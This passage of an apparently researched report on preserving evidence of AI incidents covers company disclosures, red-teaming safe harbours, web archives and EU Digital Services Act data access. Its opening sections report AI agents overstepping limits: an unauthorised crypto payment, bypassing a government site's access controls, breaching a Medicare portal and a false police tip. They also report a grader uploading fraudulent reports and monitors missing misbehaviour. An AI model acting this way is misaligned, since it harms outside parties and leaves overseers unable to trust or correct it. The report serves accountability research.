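Without such access, outsiders depend on what a company finds and decides to publish. AI companies published much more in 2026 than before, often after something had gone wrong in public. In July, OpenAI's agents were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI then created a page for cases of agent misbehaviour. In September a press report exposed another incident, on a wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI then published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports.

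By 16 October the total had reached 19 incidents. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) notes that most of them date from May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. The four it had just added were all from June, and OpenAI was unaware of three of them until August or September. In one, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September, at least 67 days later. If this had been an ordinary customer's session with a 30-day log, the record would have expired in July.

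Another of the four shows how a voluntary report can omit the fact an outsider most needs. An internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI didn't name the website, and did not immediately answer when Fortune asked. It may have a good reason for withholding the name, such as a weakness that the site's operator hasn't yet fixed. But the operator's server logs are the only record of the event that OpenAI doesn't control, and outsiders can't request them without knowing which website was involved.

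Affected parties sometimes learn of an incident no sooner than the public. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

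Anthropic's record is similar. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a review of cases in which Claude had acted on real websites without authorisation, usually by working around a restriction. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. The tip had gone to spam, so probably nobody outside Anthropic would have identified it as AI-generated.

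Finding an incident among millions of transcripts is hard, so these delays don't necessarily mean that the companies were hiding anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, describes an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that should have been included, which staff found only in August while collecting material to share with METR. That set contained a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

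The wider search found all four known cases again, which is somewhat reassuring. But a search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4), even if the cases were unrelated. These four were closely related, since they all came from tests built by the same partner with the same misconfiguration. An unfamiliar kind of incident could be harder to find.

Models used to read transcripts can also miss misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look justified. This is another reason not to extend METR's conclusion about routine monitoring beyond METR's catalogue. In OpenAI's most recent disclosed case, from 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what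 it had found in an evaluation. More generally, logs are weaker evidence if the agent they describe could alter them.

OpenAI's 19 cases, like the public cases in METR's catalogue, partly reflect how much the company chose to publish. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators, but most of what the public knows about these cases comes from voluntary disclosure.

### Secrecy and safe harbours

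Companies have defensible reasons besides privacy and trade secrets for keeping these records closed. A full account of a successful attack can help the next attacker, and rivals can use a model's reasoning to train their own models. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning from users. A less defensible reason is that a detailed record of a failure can help people sue the company.

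There are good reasons to control who reads the records, but they don't justify excluding every outsider. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group worked from redacted versions. The public report prints excerpts with names and identifying details removed, and AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review. The published material contains no sign that these arrangements exposed private data or commercial secrets.

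Researchers without an agreement are bound by the company's terms of service. Running a prompt 600 times after it once produced dangerous instructions looks much like an attempt to obtain them, and the company can suspend the account for it. The researcher can then also lose access to earlier transcripts saved in that account.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that such terms deter good-faith safety research. They asked companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect them from losing their accounts. Legal protection alone would not be enough, because most researchers are far more likely to lose an account than to end up in court. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre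 and colleagues also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected, since several products often use the same model.

The main objection is that a criminal can also claim to be doing research. In the 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues propose letting trusted bodies such as universities vouch for applicants, and giving suspended accounts a transparent appeals process. That would work reasonably well for academics but badly for an ordinary user who comes across a failure and wants to repeat it before reporting it. A company could cover that user too by promising not to suspend anyone who repeats a failure a limited number of times and promptly reports the results through its complaints form.

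A safe harbour would help most in the first weeks after an incident, while the model is still in service and the system prompt may not have changed. It would let outsiders run the 600 repeats without fear of a ban, but it would not give them the log of the original session or access to a retired model.

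## What can web archives still save, and how far can their copies be trusted?

Once a company has retired a model and deleted the logs, a dated copy of a public web page, called a capture, may be the best evidence left. A capture can preserve a post, a news report or a share link after the original has gone, as well as what a company used to tell its customers. For example, Replit's documentation has changed since The Stack quoted it in July 2025, and a capture from that month would let readers check the quotation.

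The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, runs the Wayback Machine, the largest collection of captures, with more than a trillion pages going back to 1996. Its captures are usually good evidence of what a page contained on a given day. But a growing number of news sites block the Archive's crawlers, including two of the three outlets that the AI Incident Database cites most.

### How a capture works

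A crawler is a program that visits web pages and follows the links on them. Blumenthal (2021), in *The stack*, explains how crawlers save pages for Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service for institutions:

1. The crawler asks the site's server for a page and records the exact request.
2. The server sends back the page's code, and the crawler stores this response with the time. Images and scripts are separate files, so each one needs its own request and gets its own time.
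3. If a file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) matches one already in the collection, the crawler stores a reference to the earlier copy instead of a duplicate.
4. The software packs these records into a WARC file, along with details of when, how and on which machine it made them.
5. When someone later asks for the page, replay software takes the responses out of the file and the reader's browser assembles them again.

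The WARC file format has been an international standard since 2009. According to IIPC's *WARC implementation guidelines* (2009), it extended a format that the Internet Archive had used since 1996, partly so that archives could record the crawler's requests as well as the server's responses. Any institution can store and replay a WARC file without help from whoever made it. Because the file contains what the server sent, an investigator can search the text and inspect the code, which isn't possible with a screenshot.

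Captures can also show roughly when a page disappeared. Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine* explains that the service's calendar marks successful visits in blue and "client errors" in orange. If a share link has a blue dot on 3 July and an orange one on 9 July, the transcript probably went offline in between. The exact error code matters because "not found" and "forbidden" are both orange, and "forbidden" may mean only that the site has started refusing the crawler.

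### What crawlers miss

The Wayback Machine's crawlers capture what a server sends to an anonymous visitor. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine General Information* rules out password-protected pages, pages that appear only after someone fills in a form, and private chat. That excludes most chatbot conversations, because they take place inside a user's account.

The Wayback Machine can save a transcript that has a public share link, but crawlers may never find it. They discover pages by following links, and there may be no public page that links to a transcript a user sent to a friend. The user can submit the address through "Save Page Now", which saves the page once and does not schedule further visits.

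Crawlers can also miss content that loads in the browser only after a page opens. An endless feed loads more posts as the reader scrolls, so a simple crawler may save just the first few. A video may not load until someone presses play. Archive-It offers a crawler called Brozzler that uses a real browser and captures such pages better, but warns that it still can't capture or replay some of them completely. Archive-It can also log in to some sites with a username and password, but it can't get past two-step login or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. Anyone who saves an important page should therefore open the capture and check that the text is there.

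The Wayback Machine had kept about 15% of the vanished web pages in Pew's study, according to an analysis by Internet Archive data scientist Sawood Alam that the Archive cites on its page about the recent blocks. The share is probably higher for news articles, because the crawlers tend to find sites that many other sites link to.

### Tools that users control

Several other tools let people make captures of their own. They differ in what they can reach and in who holds the result.

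| Tool | Who starts a capture | What it records | Who holds the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | The Archive's crawlers, or anyone using Save Page Now | What the server sends to an anonymous visitor | The Internet Archive |
| archive.today | Anyone | A rebuilt version of the page and a screenshot | The site's anonymous operator |
| Perma.cc | A registered user | What the server sends, and a screenshot | Harvard's law school library, which runs the service |
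| Webrecorder's ArchiveWeb.page | A user browsing as usual | Whatever the browser loads, including pages behind a login | The user |
| Bellingcat's Auto Archiver | A team that lists links in a spreadsheet | Posts, images and video files, with optional copies of the whole page | The team |

Perma.cc exists mainly to preserve the web pages that court opinions and law journals cite. It suits a tracker that needs a stable copy of each source, but like the Wayback Machine, it can't capture content inside a user's account.

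Webrecorder, a project that makes open-source archiving tools, comes closest to solving the problem of archiving private chats. Its browser extension records the traffic between the browser and the server while the user scrolls and clicks, so a user can open an old chatbot conversation and save it as a web archive. The file may include the cookies that keep the user logged in, so it is risky to publish without checking.

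Bellingcat, a group that investigates crimes and conflicts using public online material, built the Auto Archiver to collect many items quickly. The tool downloads videos, which ordinary crawlers often miss. It can also send each link to the Wayback Machine, which leaves a second copy outside the team's control.

That second copy is important because the complainant can edit the file on their own computer, and nobody else can log in to repeat the capture. The file is still worth keeping because the company can't remove it. A user with a transcript to preserve would therefore do best to record the session with the extension, create a share link, and have an independent archive save the link on the same day.

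### Reddit and the news sites

Reddit announced on 11 August 2025 that it would stop the Wayback Machine from saving anything except its homepage, which shows little more than the day's popular posts. The block covers threads, comments and profiles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reddit says its blocking the Internet Archive to stop sneaky AI scrapers* (2025). Users delete roughly half of the posts on some of Reddit's advice forums, so a first-hand account of an incident there can now easily disappear without leaving a public copy.

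The New York Times followed in late 2025. Its servers refuse the Archive's crawlers, a practice it calls "hard blocking", and it added one of them to its robots.txt file, where a site lists the crawlers it does not want. The Guardian chose a partial block. Under its arrangement with the Archive, quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, the Wayback Machine keeps The Guardian's homepages and topic pages but filters out its articles.

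A robots.txt file is only a request, and the Internet Archive said in 2017 that it would no longer obey such files in every case. But it seems to be respecting recent ones, as heise online's *Fighting AI training* found for El País and Le Monde.

In January 2026, Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard, checked a list of 1,167 news sites and found 241, in nine countries, that used these files to disallow at least one crawler it associated with the Archive. The latest count, from its May article *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026), is 382 sites in ten countries. Of those sites, 342 were local outlets and 93% were in the United States.

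The 241 blocks in January were largely the result of one company's decision. USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, owned 87% of the sites with a block, or about 210. It also owned 18% of the sites that Nieman Lab checked, which is again about 210. So practically all of its sites on the list had a block, compared with about 31 of the other 957, or 3%. Deck and Tameez later put the company's share of the January blocks at about 80%, which would raise the figure for the other sites to 5%.

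By May, Deck and Tameez had found blocks at many sites belonging to four more chains: McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. Together with USA Today Co., these are five of the seven largest local newspaper publishers in the country. The increase from 241 to 382 is a poor measure of how fast blocking spread, because Nieman Lab had added crawler names to its search and checked extra sites by hand.

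Some of the blocks may also have no effect. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Nieman Lab that the service does not use three of the crawler names that publishers and researchers associate with it. Nieman Lab kept one of them in its count because publishers who list it are trying to block the Archive. The company Originality AI based a separate figure, 23 major publications, on another of the three. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* describes that crawler as the Archive's main one. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s*, presents the 23 as part of the 241, but the two figures count different things.

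### What the blocks cost incident trackers

The number of sites is a poor measure of how much evidence the blocks remove. The Guardian and The New York Times matter far more to the AI Incident Database than two sites out of 382 would suggest, because so many of its reports come from them.

The database still has its own text of each article, but readers lose an independent copy to check it against. Losing archived copies would matter more for the OECD's monitor, which has only its summaries. If a summary and an article disagree, captures from different dates could show whether the model summarized the article incorrectly or the newspaper corrected it afterwards.

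Local papers matter because one of them may publish the only story about an incident, such as a wrongful arrest after a bad face recognition match or a school's faulty monitoring software.

Publishers can't be relied on to keep the record themselves. Columbia University researchers interviewed staff at 21 American news organisations in 2018 and 2019 and found that 19 took no steps to archive what they published online, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *A Public Record at Risk*. Staff often said they relied on the Internet Archive. BuzzFeed erased more than 4,000 articles in 2014 because they no longer met its editorial standards, according to the same report. Some newsrooms may have improved since those interviews. The Archive and two journalism organisations have begun training outlets in preservation, starting with 33 and aiming for 300 by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's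 *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

### Could AI companies take articles through the archive?

The publishers fear that AI companies they have shut out of their own sites will collect the same articles from the Wayback Machine. Their robots.txt files don't control access to those copies, which are on the Archive's site and under its rules. A Nieman Lab newsletter quotes J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, who called the blocking awful but "also rational" for this reason. Several of the publishers are suing AI companies over training data. Free copies are also awkward for the publishers because, according to *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI* (2026), they want to sell their back catalogues to the same companies.

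There is some evidence that AI companies have obtained data through web archives. The Next Web cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training datasets. In MediaPost's *Reddit To Block Wayback Machine In Effort To Prevent Content Scraping*, Reddit spokesperson Tim Rathschmidt said AI companies had scraped Reddit's data from the Wayback Machine, though he did not name any of them in that statement. The Guardian, however, had documented no case involving its own pages, and by May no news publisher had confirmed one to Nieman Lab.

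Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the concerns were "understandable, but unfounded". The Archive limits download speeds, filters traffic, and watches for new patterns of scraping. "Unfounded" is too strong, because people are evidently trying to scrape the Archive if it has to keep responding to new patterns, and Graham gave no figures for how many succeed. He also accepted that the Archive could improve its systems.

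The publishers are therefore right that the risk exists, but most of them have chosen a poor remedy. AI companies take articles by reading the archive's copies, so the archive can restrict access to those copies while still capturing pages. Robert Hahn, The Guardian's head of business affairs, said the Archive's API was the obvious place for AI companies to collect articles in bulk. According to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, Hahn considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" because its data is less well structured. On that reasoning, a publisher could block API access to its articles and leave the individual pages available, but The Guardian restricted both.

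Blocking the crawler also does little to stop a determined AI company. archive.today, for instance, ignores robots.txt files, and in 2025 the journalist Henk van Ess documented ChatGPT retrieving a full Economist article from it. Graham was reportedly negotiating with publishers in April to regain access, but if an article changes or disappears during the block, the Archive can't save the original later, even if they reach an agreement.

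### Captures that mix dates

Even a genuine capture can mislead, because replay assembles a page from files that the crawler may have saved at different times. If a file is missing for the date a reader has chosen, the Wayback Machine uses the version closest to that date. If it has no saved version, it may fetch the file from the live web.

Suppose the Archive saves an AI company's safety page on 10 July but doesn't save the page's chart until 2 August, after the company has updated it. A reader who opens the July capture sees July's text with August's chart, and could wrongly conclude that the company knew the August figures in July.

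A reader can easily find the mistake by opening the chart separately and comparing the 14-digit code in its address with the one in the page's address. Each code gives the year, month, day, hour, minute and second of the capture. A file loaded from the live web is a worse problem, because whoever controls its original address today can change what appears inside the old page. A screenshot taken at the time of the capture, which Perma.cc makes automatically, is a useful check.

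Captures can also disappear from view. Site owners can ask the Internet Archive to exclude their pages, and copyright holders can ask it to remove their work. Staff review each request but don't promise an outcome. Readers who look up the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. paper, now see a message that the Wayback Machine has excluded the address. Captures of share links face the same risk because the links are on the AI company's domain, and the company could ask the Archive to exclude them all at once. Trackers that rely on a capture should therefore keep a copy elsewhere.

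A missing capture, like a post missing from an API's results, is therefore only weak evidence that a page never existed.

### The altered captures at archive.today

archive.today has long been popular with people who collect evidence, because it saves difficult pages well and does not give site owners an easy way to remove them. In a 2023 study of fact-checkers' articles about the war in Ukraine, researchers at the University of Amsterdam found that 44% of the links to archived pages led to archive.today, against 29% for the Wayback Machine. Nobody outside knows for certain who runs it.

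In January 2026 the operator of archive.today launched a denial-of-service attack on the blog of Jani Patokallio, who had written about the operator's identity in 2023. The operator added code to the site that made visitors' browsers send repeated requests to the blog to overwhelm it with traffic. Editors of the English Wikipedia were debating whether to keep linking to archive.today when, on 18 February, evidence emerged that the operator had altered some captures. Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, reports that the operator had replaced an alias the operator used with Patokallio's name. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack*, the changes, which the operator later reversed, made it look as if Patokallio had written comments on somebody else's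 blog.

On 20 February the editors decided to stop using archive.today and to remove the roughly 695,000 existing links to it. The French Wikipedia also blocked it, but an administrator declined to block it across all Wikimedia projects because one community's decision was not enough. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that 15% of the links have no replacement, which would be about 104,000.

Some editors thought the decision hasty. One objected in the comments on Mitchsavl's article that the discussion had closed about seven hours after the report of tampering, and that there was only one known case, in unusual circumstances. Almost all of archive.today's hundreds of millions of captures are probably authentic, but outsiders can't tell which ones. The operator has shown the ability and willingness to rewrite a page over a personal dispute, and the service does not store its captures as WARC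 files that another institution could hold and compare.

The proof of the tampering survived because an editor had posted archived copies of the altered captures in the discussion. Without a second archive, the operator would have removed most of the evidence by reversing the changes.

An incident tracker can still use a page on archive.today to find an author, a date or another copy, but the page should not be the only support for a disputed fact. Copying the page into the Wayback Machine protects against later changes, but proves only what archive.today displayed that day.

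### Captures in court

The Wayback Machine has a better record than archive.today and a known institution runs it, but courts still want someone to vouch for its captures. The Internet Archive says it did not design the service expressly for legal use. It still regularly receives requests for certified records, and has a standard affidavit (a sworn statement) for people who need one.

A court may reject an archived copy that has not been properly authenticated. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a US federal appeals court held that a trial judge should not have accepted a Wayback Machine copy of an auction's terms without proper authentication. The court held that a private archive's accuracy is not certain enough to be taken for granted, though it did not find that the copy was false.

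An affidavit can establish that the Archive's records contain a particular file with a particular date, but not that the page was true, that its named author wrote it, or that every visitor saw the same thing, since a server can send different pages to different countries or to a crawler. If a capture of a share link contains a harmful chatbot reply, the affidavit supports the claim that the AI company's site displayed that text on that date.

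## What data can researchers obtain under the EU's Digital Services Act?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to request more than the public material that web archives can copy, including records that a company has never published. For example, a researcher could ask X how many of Grok's images it removed in January 2026, or when it changed Grok's filters. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025, but regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026.

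Article 40 applies only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The 28 designated services include X, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Google Search.

### Public and non-public data

Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply to the company, which must give access "without undue delay" and, where technically possible, in real time. Paragraph 4 covers the company's non-public data. Researchers apply for this data to a national regulator, which instructs the company to provide it if the application is approved. The DSA calls researchers approved this way "vetted researchers".

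The conditions below come from the text of the law, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the EU country where the company is based |
| Affiliation | None required | A research organisation |
| Money | Independence from commercial interests; disclosure of funding | The same |
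| Security | Ability to keep the data secure and protect personal data | The same |
| Amount of data | Only what the research needs | The same |
| Purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, and assessing what the company does about them |
| Results | No duty to publish | Free to the public within a reasonable time |

According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), systemic risks include illegal content, gender-based violence, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections or public security, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

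Under the affiliation rule, a civil society group can count as a research organisation if it does scientific research mainly to support its public interest mission, according to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

Paragraph 4 is more useful than paragraph 12 for investigating an AI incident after the fact, because paragraph 12 covers only public data, which excludes posts the platform has deleted. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the detailed rules for paragraph 4, gives examples of what researchers can request, including archives of content the platform has moderated, change logs for its moderation systems, and the results of tests it ran before releasing a feature. Outsiders lacked similar records when they tried to measure Grok's images.

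The same rules also spare vetted researchers the duty in X's developer terms to delete copies of posts that X has removed. A company cannot impose deletion or storage requirements that may hinder a vetted researcher's work, unless the regulator wrote those requirements into the request. This protection doesn't cover people who obtain public data under paragraph 12.

According to Coimisiún na Meán, vetted researchers may not share the data with anyone outside their application, including the reviewers of their paper, or use it for another project. The regulator can also require them to work inside a secure computing environment and not take any data out. An incident tracker could therefore cite a vetted researcher's findings but could not keep the underlying data.

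### From application to access

The delegated regulation came into force on 29 October 2025 and sets out the procedure for non-public data:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, with a separate application for each service. The application can go to the regulator in the researcher's own EU country, which makes a first assessment and forwards it, or straight to the regulator in the country where the company is based. For most very large services, that country is Ireland.
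2. The regulator where the company is based has 80 working days from submission to approve or refuse. It can take longer in justified cases if it explains the delay and sets a new date.
3. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the conditions of access and the date by which the company must comply.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for a change to the request.
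5. The regulator has 15 days to decide on the change.
6. If the company disagrees with that decision, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. If the regulator agrees, mediation must start within 20 working days and last no more than 40. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.

A company can ask for a data request to be changed only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that giving access would significantly weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the purpose of the request. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as the secure environment.

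Researchers' right to data under the Act is strong on paper. A company cannot refuse a request merely because the findings might embarrass it, though it can go to court. In Ireland, a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may need to appeal as soon as it receives the request, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

### A deleted post on the calendar

Suppose someone posts about an AI incident on Monday 7 December 2026, and a researcher applies the same day for the platform's records of the post. The table shows the latest date for each step, ignoring public holidays. The deletion rates are those Pew measured on Twitter in 2023.

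| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 December 2026 | The post appears and the researcher applies |
| 7 | 14 December | About 10% of posts from that day have gone |
| 30 | 6 January 2027 | About 15% have gone; an AI company with 30-day logs deletes its log of the session |
| 112 | 29 March | The regulator's 80 working days end |
| 127 | 13 April | Last day for the company to ask for a change |
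| 142 | 28 April | The regulator decides on the change |
| 149 | 5 May | Last day for the company to ask for mediation |
| 177 | 2 June | Mediation has to start |
| 233 | 28 July | Mediation has to end |

If everyone kept to the time limits, the researcher would wait nearly four months if the company did not object, and nearly eight if the company used every step available to it. The company would then have as long as the regulator allowed to deliver the data. Real cases will start later, because nobody can prepare an application with a data protection plan on the day of the incident.

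The delegated regulation doesn't require the company to keep the data while an application is pending, or the regulator to tell the company that someone has applied. The company may first learn of the application when the request arrives, by which time it may have deleted the records on its ordinary schedule. It can then truthfully object that it doesn't have them. The regulator must check whether the company has substantiated this and whether the loss is permanent, but it can't obtain deleted data.

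Requiring platforms to keep everything would be a bad solution, because they would have to store millions of posts that people wanted deleted, just in case a researcher asked for a few of them. A duty to keep only the records named in a researcher's application, starting when it is filed, would harm privacy much less. The Commission can already order a company to keep records for its own investigations, as it did with X's documents on Grok, but researchers can't.

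The procedure therefore works best for records that companies keep for their own purposes, such as usage statistics, change logs and lists of moderation decisions, and poorly for recovering a single session or post.

The strongest argument for such slow vetting is that some of the data is very sensitive. Platforms objected to the access rules partly because they thought researchers might handle the data carelessly. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a conference report, notes that the same platforms regularly sell such data. That weakens their objection, but a person's viewing history or private chats could still do great damage if they leaked. The dates on which a company changed a filter reveal nothing about any user, yet researchers who want only those dates face the same procedure and the same 80 working days.

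### Applications so far

In the second quarter of 2025, before the route opened, 116 researchers answered a survey by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The survey, published as *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), covered which services they planned to request data from, what types of data they expected to request and what difficulties they faced.

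Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most applicants wanted data from social media platforms, and the subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. The Commission and national regulators held the roundtable with the companies to prepare for the first requests. A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

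According to Bruns, Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference in Hamburg on 16 September that regulators had still approved none of the applications. The standard limit of 80 working days had expired for all 49 by then, since 80 working days from 19 May ended on 8 September, or a few days later with public holidays. Regulators must therefore have refused the applications or taken extra time, or the applicants had given up.

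Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) is a research team's account of its own rejected application for TikTok data. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not shown convincingly enough that it was independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. The team had some experience with the procedure, since two members had taken part in a pilot hosted by the European Research Council.

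Researchers can fix many of these problems with better paperwork, so one refusal is weak evidence that later applications will fail. It is stronger evidence that access will be slow, because a team that has to reapply waits up to another 80 working days while the company continues to delete data on schedule.

AlgorithmWatch, which X had refused data before the Grok surge, made another of the first requests. It said when it applied that it wanted to know how often people who see Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above the search results, still click through to a website. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), writing in early September, describe the group in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* as already using its vetted access. This conflicts with Weller's statement less than two weeks later. Weller's account is more likely to be right, because Weller was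 discussing the procedure in detail, while the article mentions AlgorithmWatch in passing and may have confused an application with an approval.

Applicants also have trouble finding out what to ask for. Very large services must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones highly superficial. Researchers can request data that a catalogue omits, but they then have to describe records they have never seen and show that they need them.

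The public data route has produced more, though results depend heavily on the company. X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters, according to Bruns. These shares are approximate because some of the information comes from researchers who chose to report their outcomes, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Even approved researchers can get incomplete data, since TikTok's research API has omitted videos and advertisements without explanation.

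### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

If a company refuses a request for public data, the researcher can complain to a national regulator or the Commission. The Commission does not give an opinion on individual cases, but uses complaints to decide whether a company may be breaking the rules systematically. Researchers depend mainly on the Commission because they may not be able to sue the company themselves. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a summary updated in October, concludes that the case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA against companies in court.

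The Commission has completed one case over researchers' access with a fine, against X. The dates come from the enforcement log of the European Commission:

- 18 December 2023: the Commission opens proceedings.
- 12 July 2024: it issues preliminary findings, including that X fails to give researchers access to public data.
- 5 December 2025: it fines X €120 million, partly for blocking researchers.
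- 15 July 2026: it accepts X's plan for putting things right.

The EU approved X's action plan (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026), and X has six months to carry it out. If X meets that deadline, it will finish slightly more than three years after the case began. X is also challenging the decision in court, with US government support.

The surge in Grok's sexualised images began less than four weeks after the fine. The fine made little difference to people studying the images. Fontana and colleagues, for example, still had to collect Grok's replies without X's permission. A fine cannot recover data that earlier applicants failed to get, though it can change how a company treats future applicants.

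In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. A preliminary finding gives the company a chance to respond before any final ruling. Nine months later, the log listed no fine against either company. The online marketplace AliExpress settled the issue by making binding commitments in June 2025 that covered researchers' access among other subjects.

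The Commission can threaten companies with heavy fines under the DSA, up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. But a case will probably take years, and evidence of an incident can disappear within weeks.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms. The companies had declared 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox.

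To count as a search engine under the DSA, a service must let people search essentially the whole web, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web to answer a question. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine for this reason. The DSA has no category for very large AI services, so the Commission had to use an existing one.

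It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The declared 159.1 million are users of its search function, and many conversations don't involve search. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision doesn't appear to separate search from ordinary chat. They see a case for including ordinary chat, because OpenAI must assess the risks of its service "and its related systems", and the chat function could count as one. They also mention a precedent for excluding it, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service.

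For incident research, the most important question about the designation is whether researchers can request data only about searches. If so, some of the most serious incidents will remain out of reach, because a chatbot can encourage self-harm in a conversation that involves no web search. The Commission's announcement suggests a broader scope, since it claims powers to investigate "where applicable, any related system" and lists users' mental well-being among the risks to assess. But those powers are the Commission's own, and nobody has yet tested how far a researcher's request can go.

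Reports also differ on when the new duties begin. PPC Land gives the end of December 2026, while MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November. The Commission's text allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31 August is 31 December, so only PPC Land's date fits.

As of early December 2026, researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to get data from OpenAI or Reddit. A researcher who applies for OpenAI's non-public data on 4 January 2027 could wait until 26 April for the Irish regulator's decision. Under a 30-day retention period, ordinary logs from before late March would have been deleted by then.

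Paragraph 12 will probably add little for ChatGPT, because few conversations are public. Share links might count as public data, but that too is untested. The change is more useful for Reddit. Its research API is already free, but the company decides who may use it and could withdraw it. From January, researchers who meet the conditions will have a legal right to Reddit's public posts. They will also be able to request deleted posts, if Reddit still has them, through the regulator, which should be the Dutch one. PPC Land found that the press release named Ireland and the Commission's supervision page named the Netherlands, but a later copy of the press release also names the Netherlands.

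### Which AI incidents qualify

Research under Article 40 must concern systemic risks in the EU that stem from a very large online service or from how people use it. This excludes a lot of research on AI incidents, including some that depends heavily on platform data.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched X for users' complaints about AI agents, most of which were built by other companies. X could reasonably argue that this study falls outside Article 40, because if an agent deletes someone's files and the owner complains on X, the risk comes from the agent, not from the platform. A study of how Grok behaves on X would qualify much more easily.

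| Evidence sought | Does Article 40 reach it? |
|---|---|
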